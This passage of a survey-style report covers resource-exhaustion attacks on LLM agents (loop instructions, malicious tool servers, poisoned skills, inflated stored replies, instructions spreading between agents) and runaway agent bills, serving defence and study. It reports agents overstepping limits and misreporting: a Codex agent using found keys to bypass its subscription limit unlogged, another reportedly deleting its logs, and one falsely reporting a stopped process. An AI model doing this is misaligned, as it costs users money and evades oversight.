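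They also tried blocking "wait" and similar words, much as Ding and colleagues had done. Under attack, GLM-4.7 still used 93 million tokens on HumanEval, compared with 95 million without the defence. The defence acts within a single response, but this attack adds tool calls. They did not test stricter limits on calls or filters for the list of available tools. They also left out proprietary models because testing them might have violated the providers' terms of use.

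### Loops meant to make the task fail

Earlier research on agent loops aimed to make the agent fail rather than run up a bill. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) called this malfunction amplification, because the attack makes agents more likely to get stuck in loops, which sometimes happens even without an attack. They presented the work at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference.

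Their main test used 144 tasks with simulated tools. An agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3% of them normally and 59.4% when given an added instruction to repeat its actions. The failure rate rose from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2. The agent judged whether it had completed each task, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. They did not measure tokens, so the results don't show how much the loops would have cost.

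These rates are for instructions in the user's request. The attack succeeded much less often when the instruction came from outside content, working in 20% of tests when the team put it in an email that an email agent read and in none when they put it in a data file for a data-analysis agent. The servers in *Beyond Max Tokens* also supply outside content, but they can respond repeatedly and give the agent a reason for each further step.

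Zhang and colleagues asked the underlying model to check requests for attacks. It caught every attempt to steal data but none of the loop instructions, because repeating an action breaks no policy. When asked specifically about deliberate malfunctions, it caught 20% of the complete requests that contained a loop instruction. All three models are several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about agents in 2026.

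### A truthful tool and an agent that keeps checking

A tool can prolong an agent's work without reporting anything false. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies business software whose provider charges a subscription and pays for the agent's computation. The attacker is a customer who supplies a status tool, then asks the agent to do a job and confirm that a background process has finished. The tool's output accurately describes the state of the process and contains no request for another call.

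In one test, the agent had to create a chat channel, post a message and confirm that the staff directory was up to date. It made 5 calls when the status tool reported the directory as settled and 42 when the tool reported it as still changing, 38 of them to the status tool. The agent created the channel and posted the message every time. Both runs with the changing directory ended only because they reached the limit of 40 model turns. The researchers controlled the directory's simulated status, and the tool reported it accurately.

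A second version used two independent background processes. One added an update every three seconds and the other processed one every four, so the backlog kept growing. The team varied the conditions and ran each three times with the model Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives the median number of calls.

| Condition | All calls | Status checks | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new updates | 5 | 1 | No |
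| Ten updates, then none | 37 | 33 | No |
| Continuous updates | 40 | 36 | Yes |
| Tool waits only for updates present at the first check | 22 | 18 | No |
| Tool always reports unfinished work | 40 | 36 | Yes |
| No status tool | 7 | 0 | No |

When updates were continuous, the agent made the same number of calls whether the tool reported its status accurately or always reported unfinished work. When the tool had a fixed target, the agent could finish even though new updates kept arriving. Ten updates took at least 40 seconds to process, and the agent checked 33 times while it waited. Pausing between checks would probably have avoided most of them.

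In another control, the agent used the status tool only when the request asked for confirmation, so the attack depended on the request as well as the tool. Yu and colleagues count the later calls as waste because their checks for task success covered only the channel and the message. But to the customer, confirming that the directory was up to date was part of the job.

The study also tested a recent commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Across five sets of workplace tasks, resource use rose by an average factor of 4.1 for Sonnet 5 and 19.3 for Qwen3.8-27B. On the channel task, Sonnet 5 went from 5 calls to 26 and stopped on its own, while Qwen went from 5 to 200. Qwen's factor of 40 depends on the 200-turn limit. These are selected cases, some of them the largest the team recorded, so they don't represent the effect on a typical task.

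Large increases in calls didn't always mean similar increases in cost. In a separate comparison with a limit of 40 turns, total tokens rose by a median factor of 8.7, but the factor fell to 1.62 when Yu and colleagues roughly estimated the effect of caching repeated input. The lower figure doesn't come from measured bills, but status checks produce little new text, and caching could remove much of the cost of rereading old text.

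### Malice or poor design

OverServe makes it hard to judge intent from behaviour. An honest supplier could write the same status tool without considering that a system might never settle, and an ordinary administrator could ask for the same confirmation. The attacker deliberately combines the two. Yu and colleagues tested 22 status tools. Five scanning methods flagged none of them, while one research detector flagged three and another flagged one. Stricter scanners might not help, because they would also reject honest tools with the same weakness.

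Having a language model judge the request is also unreliable. The team had a model rate the same request three times on a scale from 0 (an attempt to cause a loop) to 1 (ordinary business). One wording scored 0.40, 0.70 and 0.75. The pass mark was 0.7, so the model could accept or reject the same wording depending on the attempt.

Agents can also run without a proper limit when none of their tools are malicious. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep making costly calls. Their software reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one case, the program kept calling the model as long as its replies included web search requests, with no limit on the number of rounds. The confirmed cases are flaws in the code, not recorded runaway sessions, and the search covered only flaws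 visible there. Popular agent frameworks provide limits, but some developers leave them out or apply them to the wrong part of the loop.

Similar problems appeared in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), where researchers gave agents access to email, chat and files. The agents had conversations that wasted resources, and they responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition.

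Contradictory tool documentation can prolong an agent's work even without an attacker. In an example from *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a tool's description required a step that broke the connection it was meant to check. The agent kept following the instructions, failing and trying again. The contradiction was deliberate, but a careless developer could introduce one by accident. The effect was worse in a system that automatically rewrote and reran its code than in one where a person could step in between attempts.

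A tool's source code can sometimes reveal its developer's intent. For example, a reviewer could see that a server like those in *Beyond Max Tokens* delays a result for no technical reason. But an agent's operator often can't see that code. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that neither the model nor the program running it can normally inspect how a tool works. With OverServe, reading the code would only confirm that the tool works as described.

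To tell an attack from a mistake, an operator may need evidence from outside the software, such as whether the same customer supplied both the tool and the request, or whether the supplier fixes the problem after a complaint. Intent matters when deciding whether to ban a customer or remove a supplier, but it matters less for stopping a run, because a limit on calls works the same way in both cases.

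## Poisoned skills and stored tool output in working agents

The servers in *Beyond Max Tokens* attacked a simulated agent whose tools returned placeholder values. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) attacked a complete installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run programs, edit files and search the web. Users extend OpenClaw by installing skill files, and they can install a stranger's skill from ClawHub, a public registry, with a single command.

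The malicious skill offers an ordinary service, such as fetching news headlines. It makes the agent go through several rounds of pointless work, presented as a routine check, and a program that comes with the skill releases the correct result at the end. A malicious tool server prolongs work in much the same way, but its instructions arrive in replies, whereas a skill's instructions sit in a file that the agent consults for guidance. (OverThink's altered skill files relied on a planted puzzle instead.)

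### What the skill cost

Dong and Lu tested three commercial models with mild, medium and strong versions of the skill. Every session started fresh, and the baseline was a comparable request without the skill. The table gives medians.

| Model | Skill | Input tokens | Factor | Output tokens | Cost without cache discount | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 13,337 | 1 | 267 | $0.019 | Yes |
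| | Mild | 57,363 | 4.3 | 908 | $0.081 | Yes |
| | Medium | 91,556 | 6.9 | 567 | $0.120 | Yes |
| | Strong | 218,697 | 16.4 | 1,273 | $0.286 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 54,011 | 1 | 719 | $0.008 | Yes |
| | Mild | 149,523 | 2.8 | 2,636 | $0.022 | Yes |
| | Medium | 147,991 | 2.7 | 2,139 | $0.021 | Yes |
| | Strong | 154,844 | 2.9 | 3,667 | $0.023 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 60,593 | 1 | 343 | $0.187 | Yes |
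| | Mild | 256,792 | 4.2 | 1,943 | $0.800 | Yes |
| | Medium | 229,354 | 3.8 | 3,634 | $0.743 | Yes |
| | Strong | 310,394 | 5.1 | 5,333 | $1.011 | No |

Gemini's factor of 16.4 owes much to its small baseline. The strong skill added about 205,000 input tokens for Gemini and 250,000 for Claude, whose factor is only 5.1. The factor also varies between runs: one Gemini run that the study describes in detail reached 8.9 with the same skill. (The first version of the study, from March 2026, gave factors of 6 to 7, which other papers still quote.)

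Almost all the waste here is context that the model reads again, not output. No entry in this table exceeds 5,333 output tokens, while the attacks in *Beyond Max Tokens* could make a model write more than 57,000 extra tokens per query. Under the strong skill, between 91 and 95% of the input came from the provider's cache. Dong and Lu price cached tokens at the full input rate, so their costs are upper bounds. If a cached token costs a tenth of an ordinary one, Claude's most expensive entry falls from $1.01 to about 21 cents, and an ordinary request from 19 cents to about 5. The attack then costs the owner roughly 17 cents per request. That is easy to overlook once, but it adds up in a skill used all day, and a subscriber could run out of quota early.

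### Shortcuts and a failed recovery

OpenClaw's agents can write and run programs, so they could use a script for some of the pointless work. Gemini began by writing the work out and then switched to a script. DeepSeek used a script early on, and its input stayed close to 150,000 tokens however much work the skill required. The scripts saved output tokens, but the agent still had to complete each round, which took more calls that reread the whole context. Dong and Lu also made a version that was harder to script. It used more input than the plain skill in their recorded runs, but DeepSeek adapted its script to it.

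Claude spent more effort on trial and error. Under the strong skill, its context filled up, OpenClaw replaced the history with a shorter version, and the run ended without the expected result. This run used the most tokens of any in the table, though its count is partly reconstructed by adding the maximum context size to the tokens Claude processed afterwards. Scripting therefore limited the damage for DeepSeek, while Claude's attempts to recover increased its token use.

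How much of this activity an owner would see depends on the interface. A chat window can show every tool call. A terminal may show only short progress messages, and a scheduled run shows nothing until someone reads the logs or the usage record. In one Gemini run, the attack added nine model calls, six tool calls and 56 seconds. In a DeepSeek run with the harder version, it added six model calls, two tool calls and 24 seconds. The study measured this activity but not whether users noticed it. Dong and Lu kept scheduled runs switched off to protect their own budget, so they didn't test the least visible setting.

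### Paying for one reply many times

A poisoned skill works only while the agent keeps following its steps, but a long tool reply, once stored, can cost money on every later call even if the agent never uses that tool again. In their study of attacks through a trusted service's replies, Zhang and colleagues call such stored output "persistent billable state". Whether the output is stored depends on the host, the program that assembles the prompts and runs the agent.

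In their cost model, every later prompt contains the whole reply, whose length in tokens is *T*. In a run of *N* calls, the model reads the reply to call *i* another *N* − *i* times, so at an input price of *r* that reply adds

$$(N-i)\,T_i\,r$$

to the bill. An early reply costs more than a late one of the same length. A 10,000-token reply to the first of 50 calls adds 490,000 tokens of input. At the Opus 5.5 prices that Park and colleagues paid, that comes to $2.16 without caching and about $0.16 with it.

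Zhang and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a small test where an agent looked up a document over four model calls. When they added 400 tokens of padding to only the first tool reply, each of the next three calls grew by 404 to 407 tokens. With padding in every reply, the calls grew by 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens, so about 1,200 tokens of padding added 2,430 billed tokens. The growth disappeared when the host removed the padding before the next call. The agent found the right document in all eight sessions, but two had unexplained jumps in their token counts, so the measurements come from the other six.

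### Costs with and without the cache discount

The team's main test consisted of 243 sessions on six model families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. The hostile replies were long, encouraged further tool calls, or asked for lengthy output. The study's headline factor of 14,293 is the total input of one Mistral Large session divided by the input of its first call. Harmless Mistral sessions had a median factor of 24, so the worst attack's factor was roughly 600 times as high. Even this comparison is rough, because the harmless sessions had a different task.

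The attacks didn't always work. On Llama 3.3, all nine sessions with the simplest attack ended within two turns, and their median score was 40, slightly below the 42 for harmless sessions. Across models and attacks, the score closely tracked the number of turns.

At list prices without any discount, 69 attack sessions cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. The most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost 2.5 cents. The researchers' records don't include the cache settings for these runs, so the discounted cost of the $3.40 session is unknown.

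A separate experiment did account for caching. Agents on the providers Groq and Mistral worked on 12 tasks whose tools returned more material than the task needed. The host kept every reply in full, deleted earlier replies, or compressed them into short summaries of facts. The table shows the increase from keeping every reply in full.

| Provider | Compared with | Extra input tokens | Extra cost after cache discount |
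|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Deleting earlier replies | 38% | 22% |
| Groq | Compressing them | 33% | 21% |
| Mistral | Deleting earlier replies | 46% | 36% |
| Mistral | Compressing them | 40% | 30% |

The caching discount removed between a fifth and two-fifths of the relative increase in cost. The median difference was about a hundredth of a cent per session. In another comparison, attack and harmless sessions each lasted four turns. After discounts, the simplest attack cost 25% more than a harmless session on Groq and 31% more on Mistral. An attack that started with small replies cost 12% less than the harmless session on Groq and about the same on Mistral. Stored replies are therefore a minor expense in a short session with caching, and become a serious one only if the agent runs for a long time or the provider gives no discount.

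### Safeguards that also stop honest work

Deleting earlier replies is the simplest remedy, but agents often need them. On each provider, agents completed 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results after those replies were deleted. When the replies were compressed instead, agents completed 10 on one provider and 11 on the other. Ordinary software did the compression without extra model calls, which was easier because the test tasks had clearly defined facts to keep. Open-ended research would presumably be harder to summarise this way.

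Zhang and colleagues also tested limits on prompt size, sudden prompt growth, the number of tool calls, and money spent. The host checks all four before each new call. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The growth check stopped most of the attacks and raised a false alarm in only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens would also have stopped the recorded attacks, without a false alarm, but only after 26% of the attack had got through instead of 5%. Because recordings can't show how an attacker would respond to a limit, the team built some attacks to stay under the growth check. The other limits stopped those at a cost of at most 10.5 cents. In live tests the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and a provider's own cap on message size ended the other two.

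The limits on tool calls and spending caused more trouble. At the moderate setting, the host allowed only five consecutive turns with tool calls, and this limit interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs of 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then made the limit depend on how fast the context was growing. The new limit interrupted none of them, but the spending cap still stopped seven.

In another test of 24 tasks, 13 finished under a fixed spending cap of 10 cents per task. The cap interrupted nine others, each after nine of its ten milestones, so the customer paid for nearly the whole job and got no result. A second scheme released up to 16 cents per task as the host confirmed progress, and 22 tasks finished. It cost an average of 11.3 cents per task, compared with 9.9 for the fixed cap. A higher fixed cap might have done just as well, since the second scheme also allowed more spending.

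### Filling the memory and the disk

Agents also use memory and disk space, which don't appear on a token bill. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for places where an ordinary request can exhaust a server's supply of either. Their tool, AgentDoS, scans an agent's source code for operations that store data, then uses a language model to write and refine requests that reach them. It reports a flaw when the agent stops responding.

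The team examined 20 open-source agents that run as web services and found 36 flaws in 16 of them. Fifteen of the flaws have identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities: seven in AutoGPT, five in AgentScope and three in SuperAGI.

How an attacker can exploit a flaw depends on when the agent releases the data. If the agent releases it after one exchange, the attacker has to use up all the memory with a single request. If the agent keeps it until the chat session ends, the attacker can build it up over many messages. Some data is never released. Luo and colleagues examined this permanent storage in five well-known agents and found that 38% of the places in the code that created it belonged to tools, such as one that downloads files for a task and never deletes them. Most of the others stored logs for developers. An agent can't easily tell which files it will need again,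 so developers tend to keep everything.

The test conditions made exhaustion fairly easy because each agent ran on the minimum hardware its developers specified, or on 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk if they specified none. A larger server would take longer to fill, but data that the agent never deletes would eventually fill it. A crash may also happen while a legitimate user is working, and the maintainer could then blame that user instead of the attacker.

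Developers generally responded with stricter input checks, size limits, timeouts and quotas, though some were still working on fixes when the team submitted its paper. AutoGPT now limits each download to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task ends. These limits can also block legitimate work, since an agent reviewing a large body of literature may need more than 1 GB of papers. A token cap wouldn't help against this kind of attack, because one short request can trigger a very large download.

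### Instructions that spread between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that begins with a message to a single agent. The message keeps that agent busy producing repetitive output and makes it pass the same instruction to its neighbours, which then do the same.

The team tested two open-source systems, AutoGen and Camel, and counted an agent as blocked once it produced only the repetitive response. The table shows the average share of blocked agents in groups of ten, over ten trials. The older method is the repeated-action instruction from *Breaking Agents*, with an added request to pass it on.

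| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, older method | Camel, CORBA | Camel, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

In these groups, every agent could read every message, so the older method also spread. CORBA had a clearer advantage when agents could talk only to specific neighbours. Depending on the model and the arrangement, it blocked 57 to 98% of agents, compared with 32 to 82% for the older method. A language model that monitored the conversation for dangerous content caught less than a quarter of the attacks, because the messages contained nothing violent or forbidden.

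Zhou and colleagues measured blocked agents rather than token use, so their results are evidence of lost service but only weak evidence about cost. A long loop isn't necessarily expensive. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, someone who didn't own the agents trapped two of them in a circular exchange that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Even if all of those were output tokens billed at Opus 5.5 prices, the exchange would have cost $1.32. A single query in *Beyond Max Tokens* could use more tokens than the whole exchange.

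### Processes that nobody stops

One of the endless background jobs in *Agents of Chaos* was a polling job, which repeatedly checks for something. A polling script that watches a file uses a little processing power, but one that triggers the agent makes the model process its whole prompt each time. In Dong and Lu's tests, an ordinary OpenClaw request with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 19 cents before any cache discount. A forgotten job that made one such request every hour would cost about $4.50 a day.

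Telling the agent to stop the job may not end it. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that a background task's identifier can refer to a wrapper, a small program that launches the real process. Stopping the task can then end only the wrapper and leave the process running, even though the agent reports success. The user would have to check the computer's list of processes to find out.

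The same study compares agents with operating systems, which have managed these problems for decades. Of 116 standard operating-system mechanisms, 65 have no counterpart in the agents it examined, including resource quotas, which can limit how much memory a program uses. An agent running on a developer's computer normally has all of that developer's permissions, and any background job it starts inherits them.

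*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a partial solution, an agent that lists every background task with its status and running time. To stop a task, the agent sends a close request to the whole group of processes that the task started, then ends them by force after five seconds. This should prevent a process from surviving its wrapper, but somebody still has to read the list and decide that a job has run too long. An automatic expiry time would stop jobs that everyone has forgotten.

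### What an attacker needs, and what developers have changed

The attacks differ considerably in the access they require.

| Case | What the attacker needs | What the victim loses |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | An owner who installs it, or control of something an installed skill depends on | Tokens, and sometimes the result |
| Inflated tool replies | Control of the replies from a service that the agent already uses | Tokens on every later call |
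| Flaws in agent software | The ability to send requests to the agent's web interface | Memory or disk space, and with it service for other users |
| Spreading instruction | One message to one agent in a connected group | The work of the agents it reaches |
| Endless background job | A request to the agent, which may be an innocent one | Processing power, and tokens if the job calls the model |

Exploiting flaws in agent software requires the least access. The source code of these agents is public, so attackers can search it for flaws just as researchers do. Luo and colleagues share AgentDoS only with researchers who pass a review. Inflated replies are harder to arrange because the attacker must first take control of a trusted service. A malicious skill falls somewhere in between. A registry or a careful user can read its instructions and program files before installation, whereas nobody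 can read a remote service's future replies in advance. That inspection could still miss a skill that fetches code or data from elsewhere, since the outside source can change afterward.

Developers have been more willing to fix individual flaws than to accept responsibility for stored output. In July 2026 a new revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made each request self-contained, but it still lets the host decide how much of a conversation to keep. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen MCP server and connection projects and found at least one of the four kinds of safeguard they looked for in 17. Only one project limited cost. They reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, who closed the report because they consider it the host application's job to limit what goes back into the model's context. The researchers also place that decision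 with the host, so missing safeguards in server code are less worrying than the audit makes them look. They also contacted Mistral, Groq and the agent software makers LangChain and LlamaIndex, which were still reviewing the reports when the paper came out.

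## Runaway bills and what resource exhaustion costs in money

In most of the experiments described so far, an attack added between a fraction of a cent and a few dollars to each request. In 2026, agents in real use ran up far larger bills without any attack. The evidence for the three best-known cases is uneven. One comes from a security company's casework, one from a witness, and one from a news site that names no source.

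### An accounting agent that spent $50,000 within an hour

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes reports on the incidents its staff see. The press picked up one case from its September report, *AI risk and resilience* (2026); Pogorelec (2026) covered it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The details here come from Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

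A global financial-services company had an agent reconciling anomalies in its accounts, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a field that should have been empty), and the tool it used to format records failed. Instead of stopping or asking a person for help, the agent kept trying to correct the record. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, and disrupted live transactions. Churchill doesn't explain what ended the run or mention a refund, so presumably the company paid.

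These figures come to about $3.33 per call and more than four calls per second, which is odd for an agent that makes one model call after another. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model from July 2026, costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to *The 272K Tripwire* (Vaughan, 2026). At those prices, $3.33 buys about 111,000 output tokens, which no model can write in a quarter of a second. It could also buy a prompt of about 333,000 tokens, since Sol's input price doubles for the whole request once the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The agent must have run many calls at once, sent enormous prompts, or used paid services other than a language model. The case shows how fast an agent without a limit can spend money, but it can't be used to estimate how many tokens a loop uses.

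### A hobby network and a $6,531 bill

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the routing techniques used on the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), written by a participant, describes an agent that asked DN42's volunteers on May 9 to register it so that it could connect and build an index of the network. Its operator had given it a key to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline of the following week, when the key would expire. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide.

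According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), the agent went on to rent five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, although a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Most of the bill came from the agent's faulty error handling. When a deployment failed, the agent deployed the same equipment again, adding more servers and load balancers (which spread traffic between servers). The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

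Cross reports that the operator asked for donations and that AWS later cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894. These details may be unreliable, because Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the operator.

The bill was for rented equipment, so a token cap would have reduced it only by happening to stop the agent early. An agent with a cloud key can spend far more on renting equipment than on generating tokens.

### An estimate of $78,000

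The largest of the three figures has the weakest support. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) doesn't name the user, link to a primary report or show a bill. According to this account, someone asked Codex on July 10 to check a product's user interface. Codex started 826 further tasks, switched from GPT-5.5 to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and moved on to server software, security audits and release work. The user had set no spending limit or alert. The agent deleted most of its logs, and Cross doesn't explain what stopped it.

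The $78,000 figure may come from multiplying token counts by list prices. Counters on the user's computer recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for 104 of the tasks. If nearly all of those were repeated input that Sol read from its cache, at 50 cents per million, they would cost about $74,000. Without caching, they would cost ten times as much. The report is still unconfirmed, and Cross gives no evidence that OpenAI charged anyone this amount.

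A smaller Codex run is better documented, because the customer took the figures from a billing export. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the customer describes an agent told to keep going until it finished. When the subscription's allowance ran out, the agent wrote a program to call OpenAI's pay-per-token service, using account keys from a settings file. On July 19 the program made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453, or 24 cents per request. It could also switch to Google's Gemini, so the customer received charges from both companies. Codex's request log showed none of these calls, and the customer found them on the billing dashboard.

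### What thieves spend with stolen keys

Criminals run up larger bills than any of these by stealing the keys to companies' AI accounts and using the models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, reports that such attacks have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. The investigators drew these figures from incidents they had worked on, in industries from retail to transport. Companies that call in investigators have probably lost more than most, so the $100,000 figure reflects severe cases and can't be used to estimate the average.

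Some victims have published their own figures. Three developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI, but in February 2026 someone used their stolen key to run up $82,314.44 on Gemini in about two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* attributes the account to a Reddit post by one of the developers. Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that a three-person agency received a $14,000 AWS bill for one day after attackers extracted its keys and used them to run Claude.

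The largest recorded case of this kind involved METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March. They used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR lost no money because the model's developer had supplied the credits for free.

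| Victim | Amount | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cases seen by Mandiant and Google | Over $100,000 | One day | Over $100,000 |
| Three developers in Mexico | $82,314 | About two days | About $41,000 |
| METR | About $600,000 at commercial prices | Three weeks | About $29,000 |
| Three-person agency | $14,000 | One day | $14,000 |

METR's free credits also delayed its discovery of the theft, because staff had no bill to alert them. They were used to odd error messages from running large tests, so the signs of heavy use didn't stand out. The Stack reports that a researcher had exposed the key through a flawed app on a personal server.

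Thieves want the models' output or want to sell access to it. Mandiant describes proxy servers through which criminals pool accounts and share costs. According to SecurityBrief, the average underground price of AI account credentials more than doubled in 2026, and some password-stealing programs now search coding assistants' settings files for keys. In one intrusion, the attacker entered a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there, so a company can be billed for models it never chose to use.

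### What the published attacks would cost

An amplification factor can be converted into money only if the normal token use is known. Suppose an attack affects *N* queries, a query normally takes *b* output tokens, and the amplification factor is *A*. At a price of *p* per token, the extra output costs

$$L = N\,(A-1)\,b\,p$$

A high factor therefore causes only a small loss when *b* is small. The table shows what the token counts from earlier studies would cost at GPT-5.6 Sol's output price of $30 per million tokens. The counts come from other models, so the dollar amounts are illustrative.

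| Attack and test | Factor | Extra output tokens per query | Extra cost of 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatter Attack*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, school arithmetic | 11.9 | 2,620 | $790 |
| *Chatter Attack*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, terminal work | 2.6 | 9,336 | $2,800 |
| OverThink, o1, questions about short passages | 46 | 7,280 | $2,180 |
| ReasoningBomb, Claude 4.5, compared with factual questions | 62 | 24,300 | $7,290 |
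| ReasoningBomb, Claude 4.5, compared with competition mathematics | 2.6 | 15,110 | $4,530 |
| Malicious tool server, Mistral Large | 658 | 57,168 | $17,150 |
| Malicious tool server, Llama 3.3 | 315 | 81,570 | $24,470 |

These attacks rank differently by cost than by amplification factor, and the choice of model affects the cost about as much as the choice of attack. OverThink used about 3,900 reasoning tokens per question on Claude Fable 5, which cost 19.5 cents at $50 per million tokens, though the question would have used some of those tokens without the attack. Mistral Large used 57,255 tokens with the malicious tool server. Nobody ran that test on Fable 5, but that many tokens would cost $2.86 at the same price. The next table shows the cost of 10,000 queries of each kind at the output prices of five commercial models.

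| Model | Output price per million tokens | 3,900 tokens per query | 57,255 tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $1,950 | $28,630 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $1,170 | $17,180 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $22 | $860 | $12,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $15 | $590 | $8,590 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | $230 | $3,440 |

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes Luna as the company's fastest and most affordable model, priced 80% below Sol. An operator who sends routine questions to a model like Luna would therefore cut the cost of an attack by 80%, provided the cheaper model doesn't reason for longer.

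Both tables leave out input tokens, which can cost more than output tokens when an agent makes many calls. The 14 looping tools that Lee and colleagues tested raised average use per programming problem to 33.8 million tokens for GLM-4.6 and 6.5 million for MiniMax-M2. If nearly all the extra tokens were cached input at Sol's prices, the attack would add about $17 per problem for GLM-4.6 and $3 for MiniMax-M2, even though MiniMax-M2's token use rose by a larger factor (142 against 101). Without caching, these costs would be ten times as high, and higher still for any prompt above Sol's threshold.

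To match the accounting agent's $50,000, OverThink would have to affect about 256,000 questions at Fable 5's price, and the tool server would need about 17,500 queries. A developer who asks 50 questions a day, all of which draw on a planted page, would lose less than $10 a day. A service that answers 100,000 such questions a day would lose up to $19,500 a day if every answer used an altered page. The danger from planted text depends on how many questions an attacker can affect, and researchers have measured the cost per question much better than they have measured that number.

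### What the attacker has to spend

An attacker who sends queries from a paid account pays for the waste, and the provider earns money from the attack if the price covers its costs. With planted text, the attacker pays once and the readers pay each time. If writing and publishing a page cost $100, the victims' combined loss would exceed that after about 513 questions at Fable 5's price, or about 4,300 at Luna's. With a tool server, the loss would pass $100 after about 35 queries at $2.86 each. But the attacker also has to run the server, get people to connect to it, and tune it for the models they use, all of which adds to the attacker's costs.

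An attacker earns nothing directly from this spending, whereas someone who steals a key gets a model to use or an account to sell. The attacker needs another motive, such as harming a competitor, taking revenge or delaying the victim's work. Criminals who mainly want money would probably prefer stolen keys, even when an exhaustion attack is cheap.

### Subscriptions, owned hardware and automatic top-ups

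Subscribers lose part of their allowance when an agent wastes tokens. OpenAI's plans for individuals cost $20 to $200 a month and come with usage limits, and in July 2026 the weekly limit was the one that mattered, according to Vaughan (2026). *5.6 Custom agent profile + model selector not functioning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a problem one customer had with that month's model release. The customer had told Codex to use cheaper models for its helper agents, but they all ran on Sol at high effort, and the weekly allowance dropped from 100% to 69% in a couple of hours.

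Thirty-one per cent of a week's allowance is worth about $1.40 on the $20 plan and $14 on the $200 plan. Losing access until the limit resets could cost the subscriber far more. A subscription also doesn't cap spending if the agent can use a pay-per-token account, as happened to the forum user with the $453 bill.

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines pays for electricity and equipment. The highest energy use reported in the tool-server study was 3,159 watt-hours, which would cost about 63 cents at an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The equipment costs the same whether or not it does useful work, so the attack mainly takes capacity away from other users. The attack becomes expensive if the owner has to buy more hardware or if the system automatically rents extra machines to keep up.

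Prepaid credit normally limits a loss to the balance, but automatic top-ups remove that protection. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had set his account to add $1,000 whenever it ran out. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, that a weekend of programming had cost him $1,000. The forum user's card was charged automatically three times in a day. That user's July bill came to $812.47, despite a $600 limit set for the organisation.

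Cloud billing data lags about a day behind spending, according to practitioners cited by Wiggers, so the victim of a $100,000-a-day theft could lose that much before the first charges appear.

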